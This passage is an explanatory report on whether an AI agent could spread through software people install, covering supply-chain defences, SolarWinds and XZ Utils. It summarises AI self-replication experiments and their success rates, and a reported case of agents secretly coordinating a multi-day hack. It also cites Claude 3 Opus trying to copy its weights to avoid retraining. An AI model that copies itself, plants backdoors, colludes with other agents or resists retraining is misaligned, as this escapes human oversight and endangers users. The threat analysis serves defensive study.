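# How an AI could spread through software that people willingly install

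## How software reaches a computer, and what a foothold would give an AI

The software supply chain consists of the people, code, build machines and distribution services that a program passes through before it runs on someone's computer. Criminals and intelligence services have attacked it for years. They slip harmful code into a program that people already trust, or publish their own program and wait for people to trust it. Users then install the harmful software themselves. AI models that write software could be a new kind of attacker. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as writing code or opening accounts. An agent might offer software that people want and so gain a foothold, which is a lasting ability to run code or use data on someone else's machine.

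No public case shows an AI agent doing this from start to finish. Human attackers have long done it, and AI agents have a much shorter record, mostly from 2026, of publishing software, submitting code and entering systems without permission. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes one such episode, a UK government safety test in July 2026 in which agents took unauthorised actions online. At a U.S. Senate hearing on attacks by AI agents that September, Chris Painter asked policymakers to work from reliable facts about what observers have seen AI systems do (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Painter is president of METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI agents and has produced much of the published analysis.

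Headlines tend to call such agents "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word treats software as a person and obscures more important issues. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) avoids most of this problem by defining a rogue deployment more narrowly, as a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

### From source code to automatic update

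A small free program that shrinks photographs to fit into an e-mail, for example, starts as source code, the text that programmers write and read. Its author keeps the code in a public repository, where strangers can send a pull request, a proposed code change. A maintainer, a person with authority to accept changes and release the program, accepts or rejects it. Much of the program comes from elsewhere. Instead of writing new routines to decode image files, the author uses a package, a published unit of software that other programs can install and use. Packages are stored and distributed by a registry, a public service such as npm, PyPI or RubyGems. The image package is now a dependency of the photo program, meaning that the program cannot work without it, and the package probably has dependencies of its own. Anyone who runs the photo program is trusting its maintainer, the maintainers of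 every package it depends on, directly or indirectly, and the security of all their accounts, though hardly any user could name these people. This is the reason for dependency auditing, the practice of checking a program's packages for known flaws, harmful code or suspicious changes.

The next step is the build, in which a server fetches the dependencies, translates the source code into a form that a computer can run, and packs the result into one file. Users therefore also depend on whoever runs that server, since the file they install may differ from the public source code, even if a volunteer has read every line of that code. To make such differences detectable, defenders use reproducible builds, which produce an identical file each time anyone repeats them from the same source. Outsiders can then run the build themselves and compare their file with the published one.

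The author then signs the file. Code signing attaches a cryptographic mark that shows which key holder issued the file and that it has not changed since. Windows and macOS check for the mark and warn users when it is missing. A valid signature does not show that the program is safe, because the file may have contained harmful code when it was signed. In 2020, customers of the software company SolarWinds received signed updates with harmful code in them. Some projects therefore also publish provenance, a signed record of which source and build system produced the file.

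Developers publish the file on a website, in an app store or, if it is meant for programmers, in a package registry. Apple and Google review apps before listing them. The large package registries generally accept an account holder's upload at once and search for harmful code afterwards, so the first people to install a new version are in effect testing it. Defenders therefore recommend a cooldown, a deliberate wait before installing a newly released version.

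What an installed program may do depends on the machine. A phone app or browser extension runs within limits and must ask permission to use the camera, see the contacts or read web pages. On a desktop computer, a program has traditionally run with all the rights of the person who started it. A photo program can usually open tax returns as well as pictures, and send either to any server on the internet. Recent versions of macOS ask before a program opens certain folders, and running a program in a sandbox further restricts what it can reach. An installer given the administrator's password can change the operating system itself. A package inside another program runs with that program's rights, usually without a permission request of its own, whether on a laptop or a bank's server.

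Finally, software can arrive through automatic updates. Perhaps once a day, the photo program checks a server for a newer version and installs what it finds. Security engineers favour this because it repairs known flaws on machines whose owners would never bother to update them. But it can also turn a single installation into a foothold, because someone who clicked "install" in March has in effect accepted every later version, from whoever holds the signing key and the maintainer's account at the time. If the author sells the project or hands it to a helpful volunteer, the new maintainer inherits the users' trust, and in most cases nobody asks the users.

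### Three things that can spread

Talk of an AI "spreading" through software runs together three events that need quite different resources.

The model itself may spread. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-replication as an AI model deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica needs the weights, the large file of numbers that makes up a trained model. It also needs a harness (the software through which a model uses tools) and a machine powerful enough to run both.

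AI-written code may spread while the model that wrote it stays where it was. The photo program would be an example if an agent had written it and kept control of its updates. Such code can follow fixed instructions, or it can report to the agent over the internet and carry out the instructions the agent sends back. If the developer shuts the agent down, the code remains on people's machines, though perhaps with nobody left to direct it.

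Text may spread from one agent to another and change what they do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi in which a hostile prompt passed itself between applications that use language models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a real case from the summer of 2026, in which agents at OpenAI used an unsanctioned shared message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Text can spread this way without anyone moving model weights or installing anything, but it has an effect only where an agent already reads it.

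When an AI gets its code onto a computer, the model itself does not come with it, mostly because of its size. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a Chinese model that anyone can download, take up about 119 gigabytes. Air and colleagues ran it on two H100s, data-centre graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 gigabytes of memory each. An ordinary laptop has 8 to 32 gigabytes of memory and no such processor. A photo program on a million laptops would therefore let its author read files and run small tasks on all of them, but run a large model on very few. An agent that runs on one of the most capable models, such as Claude or GPT, would also have to steal the weights first, because it works through the company's servers and does not normally hold them.

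The size barrier is getting lower. Air and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only a single A100, an older data-centre GPU. They say the best consumer graphics cards could probably run it too, but such cards are still owned by only a small minority of the people who might install a free photo tool.

Risk assessors also distinguish between these events. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk lists the nine pathways to disaster that the company considered. One is backdoors in code, meaning hidden code that gives its author access users did not agree to, and another is a model that copies itself out and operates on its own. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) similarly separates events that have happened, which are agents breaking into systems and breaking out of their enclosures, from events that remain hypothetical, including full escape.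 It counts access through trickery as breaking in, so software that people install under a false impression belongs in that category.

### Five conditions

The claim that an AI could reach many computers through willing installation comes down to five conditions, and all of them have to hold:

1. The AI can make useful software.
2. People adopt it.
3. The AI keeps influence over the software after installation.
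4. The access is worth something to the AI.
5. Nobody notices in time.

Each case in the following sections tests one or more of these. An attack by humans on trusted software is evidence about influence and how soon somebody notices, but it doesn't tell us whether an AI could have done the work. When a project accepts code from an AI agent, that is evidence about usefulness and adoption, even if the code is harmless.

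Usefulness is the easiest condition for an AI to meet. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and estimated its "time horizon" at about 2 hours 40 minutes, meaning that the model succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a human expert that long. Shrinking photographs is a modest job by that standard, and later models are stronger. Adoption is harder to predict, because many useful programs never attract users. To attract them, an agent would need either a reputation or a place in a project that already has one.

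After installation, an AI could influence a program through updates, a server that the program consults, or instructions fixed in advance. Defenders can interrupt each of these: a registry can withdraw a package, a hosting company can close a server, and an AI developer can switch off the agent. However, the backdoor entry in Anthropic's list of pathways describes code that would help *future* misaligned models, so a backdoor could still benefit another model after the one that wrote it is switched off. The later model might not know of the backdoor or use it.

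The value of a foothold depends on what the AI lacks. A foothold is a poor way to get computing power. Air and colleagues put the rental price at $1 to $2 an hour for an A100 and $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, so an agent with a little money could rent better hardware than it would find on thousands of laptops. Ordinary machines do offer private documents, passwords, access to an employer's network, and a presence that the AI's developer cannot revoke by closing an account.

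"In time" means before the AI has got what it wanted the access for. The usual measure is the time undetected, from the first distribution of the harmful code to its public discovery. Meeting the other four conditions makes this one harder to meet. A program with many users also has many people who might inspect it, the most valuable machines tend to belong to organisations that pay someone to watch them, and code that keeps in touch with a distant agent creates traffic that a defender can record. An AI that could meet each of those four conditions separately might still fail because meeting them together made it conspicuous.

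### Experiments in self-replication

Researchers have studied how an AI model could copy itself to other machines far more than how it could spread through software that people install. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an early analysis that METR published in November 2024, treated agents that acquire their own resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Later experiments tested separate parts of the problem, and Air and colleagues cite two from 2025. In one, Pan and colleagues gave an agent direct access to a second machine, and a mid-sized Qwen model copied itself there in 70% of attempts. The other, RepliBench, is a set of tests that splits replication into skills such as obtaining resources and deploying a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had success rates above 50% within ten tries on 15 of its 20 families of tasks. Nobody had yet asked an agent to break into a machine and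 then copy a model onto it.

Air and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research did that in May 2026. They gave an agent on one machine a single prompt telling it to take control of a second machine and set up a working model there, and no human helped after that. The second machine ran a web application with one easy weakness they had built in and none of the defences a company would add. They tracked eight steps, four for gaining control and four for copying, and counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests. The Qwen models copied themselves, while the Claude and GPT models, whose weights stay on company servers, copied Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

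| Model | Weights copied | Runs without refusal | Working copies | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | its own | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | its own | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 29 | 81% |
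| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 36 | 12 | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and the largest Qwen model in 77 of 124. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's success rate falls to about 15% and Opus 4.6's to about 72%. Refusals are not a reliable defence, because anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing.

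The intermediate steps are more informative about footholds than the final rates. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs but produced a working copy in only two. The largest Qwen model gained control in 30 of its 47 runs and finished with nine copies. In this set-up, gaining access was much easier than getting a copy of the model running, and only the newest Claude did the second nearly as often as the first.

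The team also had copies repeat the whole job against new targets. With the largest Qwen model, 9% of runs succeeded at the second machine and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and reached others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, at which point the researchers stopped it.

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment had considerable limits. The agent had its target's address, and every target had a suitable GPU, which few servers on the internet have. The researchers think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and well enough equipped, and they did not test that stage.

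### Reasons for worry and reasons for doubt

Nobody has to build these abilities into a model on purpose. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that the progress that makes models better programmers also makes them better at writing code that replicates them. The Palisade results are consistent with this, since the Claude models went from 6% to 81% in nine months. Air and colleagues report a similar rise in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. They add that once an agent has spread across machines with different owners, no single switch can turn it off, so defenders have to find and disable every copy.

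For its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It judged that agents working inside these companies in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. It found that they lacked the means to make such deployments highly robust against security measures, but expected that limit to weaken substantially within months. The assessment depended on the companies' cooperation, since each could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. METR also acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor central.

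METR had been much more sceptical six months earlier. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it called rogue replication "very unlikely" for agents that OpenAI might develop in the following six months if existing trends held. METR's worst-case extrapolation put the time horizon at 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it thought even 20 hours would be too little for an agent that must acquire and defend resources while fraud teams and police look for it. METR also argued that agents do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks. For example, models that solved hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. The forecast came with caveats, since OpenAI had to approve the text and METR relied on the company's unverified assurances, and the six months it covered are over.

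Time-horizon measurements have since become less reliable. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and did not consider its own time-horizon figures a robust measurement of that model. It still held that limited capability did more than good alignment to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control, and it expected alignment to matter more as models improve. Reassurance based on limited capability does not carry over to stronger models.

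It is also unclear whether an AI would attempt any of this. Air and colleagues note that the UK institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations. When models have tried to copy their weights, researchers had usually set up a trigger. Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The Hugging Face incident weakens this doubt somewhat because it involved real, unsanctioned action over several days, although the agents spread text among themselves, not copies of a model. The doubt does not apply when a human criminal gives an agent the task.

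Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards but had dropped it by 2026, and that OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up a release. The companies may have judged that other dangers will arrive first. These changes do not show that AI models lack the ability, and the Palisade rates rose over the same period.

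Only some of these doubts apply to software that people install. The shortage of GPUs would hardly affect a photo program, and a well-defended server is less of an obstacle when its owner installs the program. METR's point about staying reliable while others are hunting for the culprit applies in full, and so does the problem of discovery. Air and colleagues compare the 30 to 60 minutes that one replication took with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant. They also list signs that defenders could watch for, such as very large file transfers and unexplained GPU use. Code that merely sits inside a useful program would show neither. But every user, rival and security company that downloads a published program can analyze its code. The best evidence so far on how long that takes in practice comes from attacks by humans.

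## SolarWinds: harmful updates with a valid signature

SolarWinds is a Texas software company whose program Orion monitors the computer networks of large organisations. In spring 2020 it unknowingly sent customers Orion updates containing a backdoor. The updates carried the company's genuine signature. The intruders were people, probably working for a government. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, attributes the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Orion was already useful and widely used, so the intruders did not need to write a good program or attract users. The case is evidence about the later conditions: keeping influence after installation, getting something out of the access, and avoiding discovery.

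### From the first intrusion to the discovery

The intruders spent more than a year inside SolarWinds before customers received anything harmful. In *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, published in January 2021, SolarWinds dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. About four months later, in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, it reported that the intruders had had access to its development systems and e-mail for at least nine months before October 2019, so since about January of that year. SolarWinds could not establish how they first got in, but it named three likely routes: an unknown flaw in another company's product, guessed passwords, or a trick played on an employee.

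In October 2019 the intruders put test code into an Orion release to see whether they could change the product, and nobody noticed. They began inserting the backdoor, which investigators call SUNBURST, on 20 February 2020, and SolarWinds released the affected versions between March and June. The intruders then removed the harmful code from the company's systems, but it remained in the copies that customers had already installed.

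The attackers inserted their code during the build, and SolarWinds found no changes in its source code repository. The company checked its source code and signed its releases, but it did not check that the releases matched the source code.

When SolarWinds went back through its support records, it found two earlier customer reports that it now thinks may have been related to the backdoor. It had investigated the first with the customer and two outside security companies without finding the cause. The second, from November 2020, didn't lead to the backdoor's discovery either.

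SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020, after the security firm FireEye investigated a break-in on its own network, in which intruders took sensitive tools, and traced it to Orion. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that FireEye declined to say exactly when it had learned of the intrusion. The attack went undetected for about nine months. It might have gone undetected for longer if the intruders had not broken into FireEye, whose business is investigating break-ins.

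### 18,000 downloads and fewer than 100 break-ins

In January 2021, US agencies said in a joint statement published by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, that about 18,000 customers were affected but "a much smaller number" had suffered further intrusion (CISA, 2021). Investigators had by then identified fewer than ten government agencies in the smaller group. News reports often gave the number of victims as 18,000.

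SolarWinds later explained that 18,000 was an upper limit based on its download records. Some of those customers never installed the update. Others installed it on a server without internet access, so the backdoor could not contact its operators. Among the rest, a sample of DNS data (records of the internet names that computers look up) suggested that only a very small proportion had any contact with the attackers' server. The company put the number of customers actually hacked at fewer than 100. SolarWinds had an interest in a low figure, and a sample can miss cases, but the company says that government estimates agree with its own.

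The importance of a foothold therefore depends on how the attacker uses it. These operators wanted intelligence from particular organisations and seem to have ignored nearly everyone else. An attacker with other aims might choose differently, so the ratio is a poor guide to what an AI agent would do with the same access. The case gives firmer support to the common advice to let a server connect only to the addresses its work requires, because servers with no route to the internet were safe from SUNBURST even with the harmful update installed.

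### What a code signature shows

Code signing depends on a pair of keys. The software company keeps the private key secret, and anyone may have the public key. For Windows programs, a certificate authority checks the company's identity and issues a certificate that ties its name to the public key. Apple issues certificates to Mac developers itself. Signing and checking then go as follows:

1. When the build is finished, the company computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that comes out differently if anyone changes even one character.
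2. It uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature, and attaches the signature and the certificate to the file, usually with a record of the time.
3. The user's machine computes the hash again from the file it has received.
4. It uses the public key to check that the signature fits this hash.
5. It checks that the certificate comes from an authority it trusts, was valid at the time of signing, and has not been revoked.

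To sign a file f, the company computes its hash H(f) and then the signature s = Sign(private key, H(f)). The user's machine receives a file f′ and tests whether Verify(public key, H(f′), s) holds. If it does, f′ is the file that the key holder signed. Neither step tests what the file does when it runs.

The check also doesn't show whether the key holder deserves trust. Schmid, Gaspar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Software Supply Chain Smells* that a valid signature proves only that a particular key produced it. The key might belong to a stranger, or a thief might have used it. They argue that a person or an organisation's policy has to settle this, because software cannot. That is a lot to ask of users when installing an average npm package means trusting 79 further packages and 39 maintainers, according to a figure the paper cites.

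Even a careful Orion customer would have been reassured on this point, because the key belonged to SolarWinds and SolarWinds had used it. The harmful code was in the file before the first of the five steps, and all five then worked correctly. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) describes how the company signed the resulting file and sent it out through its usual update process. WHYY's *A 'worst nightmare' cyberattack* describes customers logging in to the company's website, typing a password, and waiting for the update to arrive.

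Signing is still worth having, partly because it lets defenders withdraw trust, though only after somebody has noticed a problem. Attackers once distributed a harmful version of CCleaner, a popular clean-up tool for Windows, that was signed with a valid certificate. Schmid and colleagues note that the certificate was revoked once the breach came to light.

If an AI agent published its own program, a harmful later update could have a valid signature, just like the first version. The certificate would at least connect the program to a verified identity, so investigators would have a place to start.

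### Provenance and the SLSA levels

A provenance record covers how a file was built, which is the step that went wrong at SolarWinds. It lists the file's hash, the repository and version of the source code, and the system that built it. Users can check whether these details match what they expect, for instance whether a package comes from its project's official repository. On npm, a service called Sigstore signs the records and keeps a public log of them.

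Such a record is only as reliable as the system that writes it, so a framework called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades builds by how hard it would be to falsify their provenance. Google proposed SLSA in 2021, and the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, now maintains it. SLSA came after the Orion attack, but its levels can still be applied to the case.

| Build level | What it requires | What it would have shown for Orion |
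|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the file was built | The right source code and the right build system |
| 2 | A dedicated build platform that creates and signs the record | The same, with protection against later changes to the record |
| 3 | A hardened platform that isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps | The same, if the intruders had still managed to take over the platform |

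At levels 1 and 2, the record would have been accurate but useless to the customer. It would have correctly shown that Orion came from SolarWinds' source code and build system, but not that an intruder had interfered in between. Level 3 might have made the interference harder, but the published accounts don't establish whether it would have stopped people who had already been inside the company's development systems for a year.

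SolarWinds now guards against this kind of attack by building its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and comparing the results. An intruder would have to make the same change in all three to escape notice. The method is similar to reproducible builds, but the company does the checking internally.

The same separation would help against an AI agent working inside a software company. An agent with access to one build system would be in roughly the same position as the SolarWinds intruders. Ensuring that no single account, human or AI, controls every build environment limits what each account can do alone.

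A missing provenance record can also be a warning sign if a package has always had one before. Schmid and colleagues describe an attack on Nx, a widely used build tool, in which attackers published a compromised version without a record. In October, GitHub (2026), the Microsoft subsidiary that owns npm, released for public testing a package firewall that checks for such "attestation downgrades".

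### Trusted publishing

For years, a project that released its packages automatically had to store a password-like token on its build system, and anyone who stole the token could publish in the project's name. Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token. The maintainer tells the registry which repository may publish a package and which workflow (a file of instructions for an automated build) in that repository may do so. When the workflow runs, the build provider issues a signed statement identifying the repository and workflow. If these match the ones the maintainer named, the registry grants permission to publish that expires within minutes.

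Trusted publishing would not have stopped the Orion updates. SolarWinds distributed the program itself, but even if it had used a registry with trusted publishing, the registry would have accepted the updates because they came from the approved build system. The method protects against the theft of publishing credentials, which the intruders did not need because SolarWinds published the updates.

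Trusted publishing has nonetheless become the method that registries recommend. PyPI, RubyGems and npm all offer it. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) announced it for all npm packages that July, with provenance records by default. In April 2026, GitHub's *npm trusted publishing now supports CircleCI* (2026) announced support for a third build provider and said that the method now covered "a large majority" of npm publishers. That figure counts publishers whose build provider is supported, many of whom may not have switched to trusted publishing. Automatic provenance is narrower than trusted publishing because it requires a public package from a public repository and does not yet work with CircleCI, according to npm's documentation, *Trusted publishers*.

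Schmid and colleagues checked the dependencies of 50 heavily used packages on npm and 50 on Maven, the main registry for Java, for warning signs. Missing signatures and missing links to source code were the main problems on Maven, while most warning signs were rare on npm. They attribute this difference to npm's stronger registry-level guarantees. They add that a package without warning signs may still be unsafe, since their tool does not inspect the code itself.

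Two incidents in 2026 also involved harmful releases with valid provenance. On 1 June, attackers who had taken over a maintainer's account published credential-stealing versions of more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages. Boost Security Labs' *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the packages had valid SLSA provenance and that npm accepted them through trusted publishing. Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) describes another compromised npm package with valid provenance, from September. As with Orion, the harmful releases came through the approved route, and the checks confirmed only that they had done so.

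To address this gap, npm's documentation recommends adding a human decision. Projects can require approval before a release workflow runs and restrict who may mark a version for release. They can also use staged publishing, in which the build system submits a new version and a maintainer approves it after logging in with a second factor, such as a code from a phone. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that, since early September, the maintainer can approve a staged version only after a malware scan has finished. npm also plans to end direct publishing with tokens that skip the second factor, and GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) gives January 2027 as the target.

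An approval step would help most when an attacker starts a release the maintainers did not expect. It would probably have done little for Orion, because SolarWinds was expecting its spring updates and the source code looked normal. A malware scan might also have missed the backdoor, since the backdoor went undetected on well-defended networks for months.

OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm*, guidance from a nonprofit that supports JavaScript projects, favours manual releases from a maintainer's own computer over automated publishing for security-critical packages with a small, trusted team. It describes automated publishing as a reasonable balance for larger teams, but says it adds complexity and risk. A manual release leaves no shared build system for an intruder to take over, but its security depends on the maintainer's computer, and it lacks the automatic provenance record.

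### The npm flaw reported in October 2026

Trusted publishing also depends on the registry identifying the right repository. In June 2026 the security company Bloom Security told GitHub that npm did not always do so. When a maintainer set up trusted publishing, npm recorded the repository's name but did not check its permanent ID number until the first release. Bloom counted more than 1,500 packages that this left open to takeover, because names on GitHub can pass from one owner to another.

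*npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the packages were downloaded more than a million times a month in total, or several hundred times each on average. Most were therefore small, though a large package can depend on a small one. Bloom does not know whether anyone exploited the flaw.

GitHub announced its fix on 2 October. A new trusted publishing arrangement now expires after 48 hours unless the project uses it to publish successfully. According to npm's documentation, the first successful release binds the arrangement to the repository's "immutable identity", so a maintainer who moves to a different repository has to set up a new arrangement. GitHub told Zorz that the expiry "limits the risk of trusting a repository or project name that changes ownership". npm also stopped accepting trusted releases from workflows triggered by comments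 on a project's discussion page, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

GitHub already knew about this kind of weakness. In April, GitHub (2026) had announced that the identity statements its build system sends to cloud services would include permanent numbers by default, because a recycled name could give a new owner access meant for the old one. GitHub received Bloom's report on 6 June and confirmed it three days later, but the fix took almost four months. Bloom says that six follow-up messages after 8 July went unanswered. Zorz notes that GitHub's statement leaves unclear whether arrangements that had already published before the change are now tied to the permanent number. npm advises maintainers to review their trusted publishing settings regularly, and anyone in doubt can delete an old arrangement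 and create a new one.

Bloom argues that AI coding agents make such flaws more serious because they install packages without a person choosing each one. Using data from dozens of organisations, it estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. If that is right, much of the software people "willingly" install is already installed without anyone looking at the package's name or origin. GitHub's package firewall, which is partly a response to this, sits between coding agents and the registries. It checks each download against known malware reports and can block new releases until a waiting period has passed. So far it is available only to customers of GitHub's enterprise cloud service, whose administrators have to set the rules and direct their agents through it.

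## XZ Utils: a trusted volunteer who planted a backdoor

The founder of XZ Utils gave the attacker the authority to release the software, so the attacker didn't have to break in as the SolarWinds intruders did. XZ Utils is a free set of tools for compressing files, and most Linux systems include it. The founder, Lasse Collin, designed its file format with others between 2005 and 2008 and maintained the project as an unpaid hobby. In February 2024 a second maintainer, using the name Jia Tan, released a version that contained a backdoor. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was, or whether one person or several used the name.

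### Two years of useful work

Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) reconstructs the attack from mailing lists and the project's code history. Tan sent a first small change to the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, adding a settings file for text editors. The second, a month later, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. More followed, and Cox finds nothing wrong with these early changes even in retrospect. By late April 2022, Collin had accepted four of them.

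Then strangers began to complain. On 22 April an account named Jigar Kumar objected that one of Tan's changes was still waiting. In May a second account, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of XZ, and Collin apologised for being slow and said that Tan might take on a bigger role. In June Kumar wrote that nothing would improve without a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and that XZ was an unpaid hobby project. Ens sympathised and suggested passing the project on. On 29 June Collin wrote that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". Cox thinks someone probably invented the complainers to push Collin into giving Tan more control. Many of their e-mail addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in data from breaches.

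Tan's authority grew in steps. Collin added Tan to the project's GitHub organisation in October 2022, and a month later bug reports began going to both of them. By 30 December Tan could change the code directly. Collin built his last release before the attack in January 2023, and Tan built a release for the first time on 18 March. Tan's first harmful release, which contained the backdoor, came almost a year later, about 28 months after Tan's first contribution.

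By then Tan could write a change, accept it, build the release and sign it. The Intercept (2024) notes that Tan's code no longer needed anyone's approval. Code signing did not stop the backdoor because Tan's signature was valid. In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected* (2025), the Debian developer Otto Kekäläinen points out that part of the harmful material went straight into the project's main code without a pull request or a review. Kekäläinen wants Debian developers to routinely review one another's changes to Debian's own packages. A similar rule at XZ would have required a second person to review Tan's changes, but the only other maintainer was exhausted.

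Nearly all the work that earned this trust was routine programming, of a kind that AI agents now also contribute to open-source projects.

### Five weeks in circulation

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Tan publishes XZ 5.6.0, the first release with the backdoor |
| 26 February | Debian, a large Linux distribution, adds it to "unstable", its development branch |
| 27 February | Tan begins e-mailing a developer to get it into Fedora 40, another distribution |
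| 4 March | Red Hat's distributions start to see memory errors in the new version |
| 5 March | Debian moves 5.6.0 to "testing", the branch that becomes its next release |
| 9 March | Tan publishes 5.6.1, also with a backdoor |
| 25 March | Hans Jansen, an account that had sent XZ two changes in June 2023, asks Debian to adopt 5.6.1 |
| 27 March | Debian adopts it |
| 28 March | Tan asks Ubuntu to adopt it; Andres Freund privately warns Debian and other distributions |
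| 29 March | Freund publishes the warning |

The backdoor therefore went undetected for 34 days, compared with about nine months for the Orion updates. It targeted SSH servers, the programs administrators use to log in to remote machines. Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora had modified their SSH server in a way that made it depend indirectly on XZ's library. On an affected machine, the attacker could have run any command without logging in. Because distributions try out new versions in their development branches first, the altered releases mostly reached people running test versions, such as Debian's unstable branch and the Fedora 40 beta. The delay before a stable release works like a cooldown for everyone who waits for it.

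Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident. In the public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) describes noticing over several weeks that SSH logins on Debian test machines used a lot of processor time and took about half a second longer, and that a memory-checking tool reported errors. Freund traced the problems to XZ's library and at first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but then found that the backdoor came from the XZ project itself.

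Other people had seen the memory errors more than three weeks before the warning. But such reports normally go to a project's maintainers, and Tan was the maintainer who responded to these. Kekäläinen thinks the backdoor would probably have gone unnoticed for months or years if it had not slowed SSH down. That can't be tested, but the distributions' routine checks had stopped neither release.

An unrelated change might have ended the attack anyway. On 29 February, a developer proposed removing XZ's library from the chain of dependencies that led to SSH, as part of a wider effort to reduce those dependencies. The project concerned accepted the change on 5 March, and Cox judges that it would have defeated the backdoor once distributions adopted it. When a program depends on fewer packages, fewer maintainers have power over it, whether or not anyone suspects them.

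### How two parties check one build

Reproducible builds are the defence that people most often bring up in connection with XZ. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, base trust in a file on agreement between several independent builders. The check goes like this:

1. A distribution builds a program and publishes the file, together with a record of the source, the tools and their versions, and the build instructions.
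2. A second party fetches the same source, installs the same tools and follows the same instructions on its own machine.
3. Each party computes the hash of its file.
4. They compare the hashes. If these differ, somebody has to find out why.

This example uses the photo program from the beginning, with a distribution and a university as the two builders. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters.

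| What happened | Distribution's hash | University's hash | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built the same clean source | 4be1 | 4be1 | Match |
| Each build wrote the current time into the file | 4be1 | 90c7 | Mismatch, false alarm |
| An intruder altered the file on the distribution's build server | d2f8 | 4be1 | Mismatch, real alarm |
| The source was already harmful | a65e | a65e | Match, harmful file |

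Let B(S, T, I) be the file produced by building source S with tools T and instructions I. The distribution publishes a file f, the university computes f′ = B(S, T, I), and they compare the hashes H(f) and H(f′). If the hashes match, then for all practical purposes f = B(S, T, I).

A match therefore doesn't show that S is safe, that S is the code reviewers have read, or that T is trustworthy. It is also weak evidence if one intruder controls both builders. On the first limit, Levsen (2026) points out in *Reproducing Debian in the real world* that insecure software is still insecure when it builds reproducibly. Within those limits the check is strong, because an attacker who has taken over one build server must also take over the others to get past it. Malka and Engelen (2026) explain in *Lila* that the check complements signing by verifying what somebody built.

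The third row is the SolarWinds case. Someone outside the company could have exposed it by rebuilding Orion, if the build had been reproducible and they had been given access to the source. XZ belongs in the fourth row.

### XZ's archive and its repository

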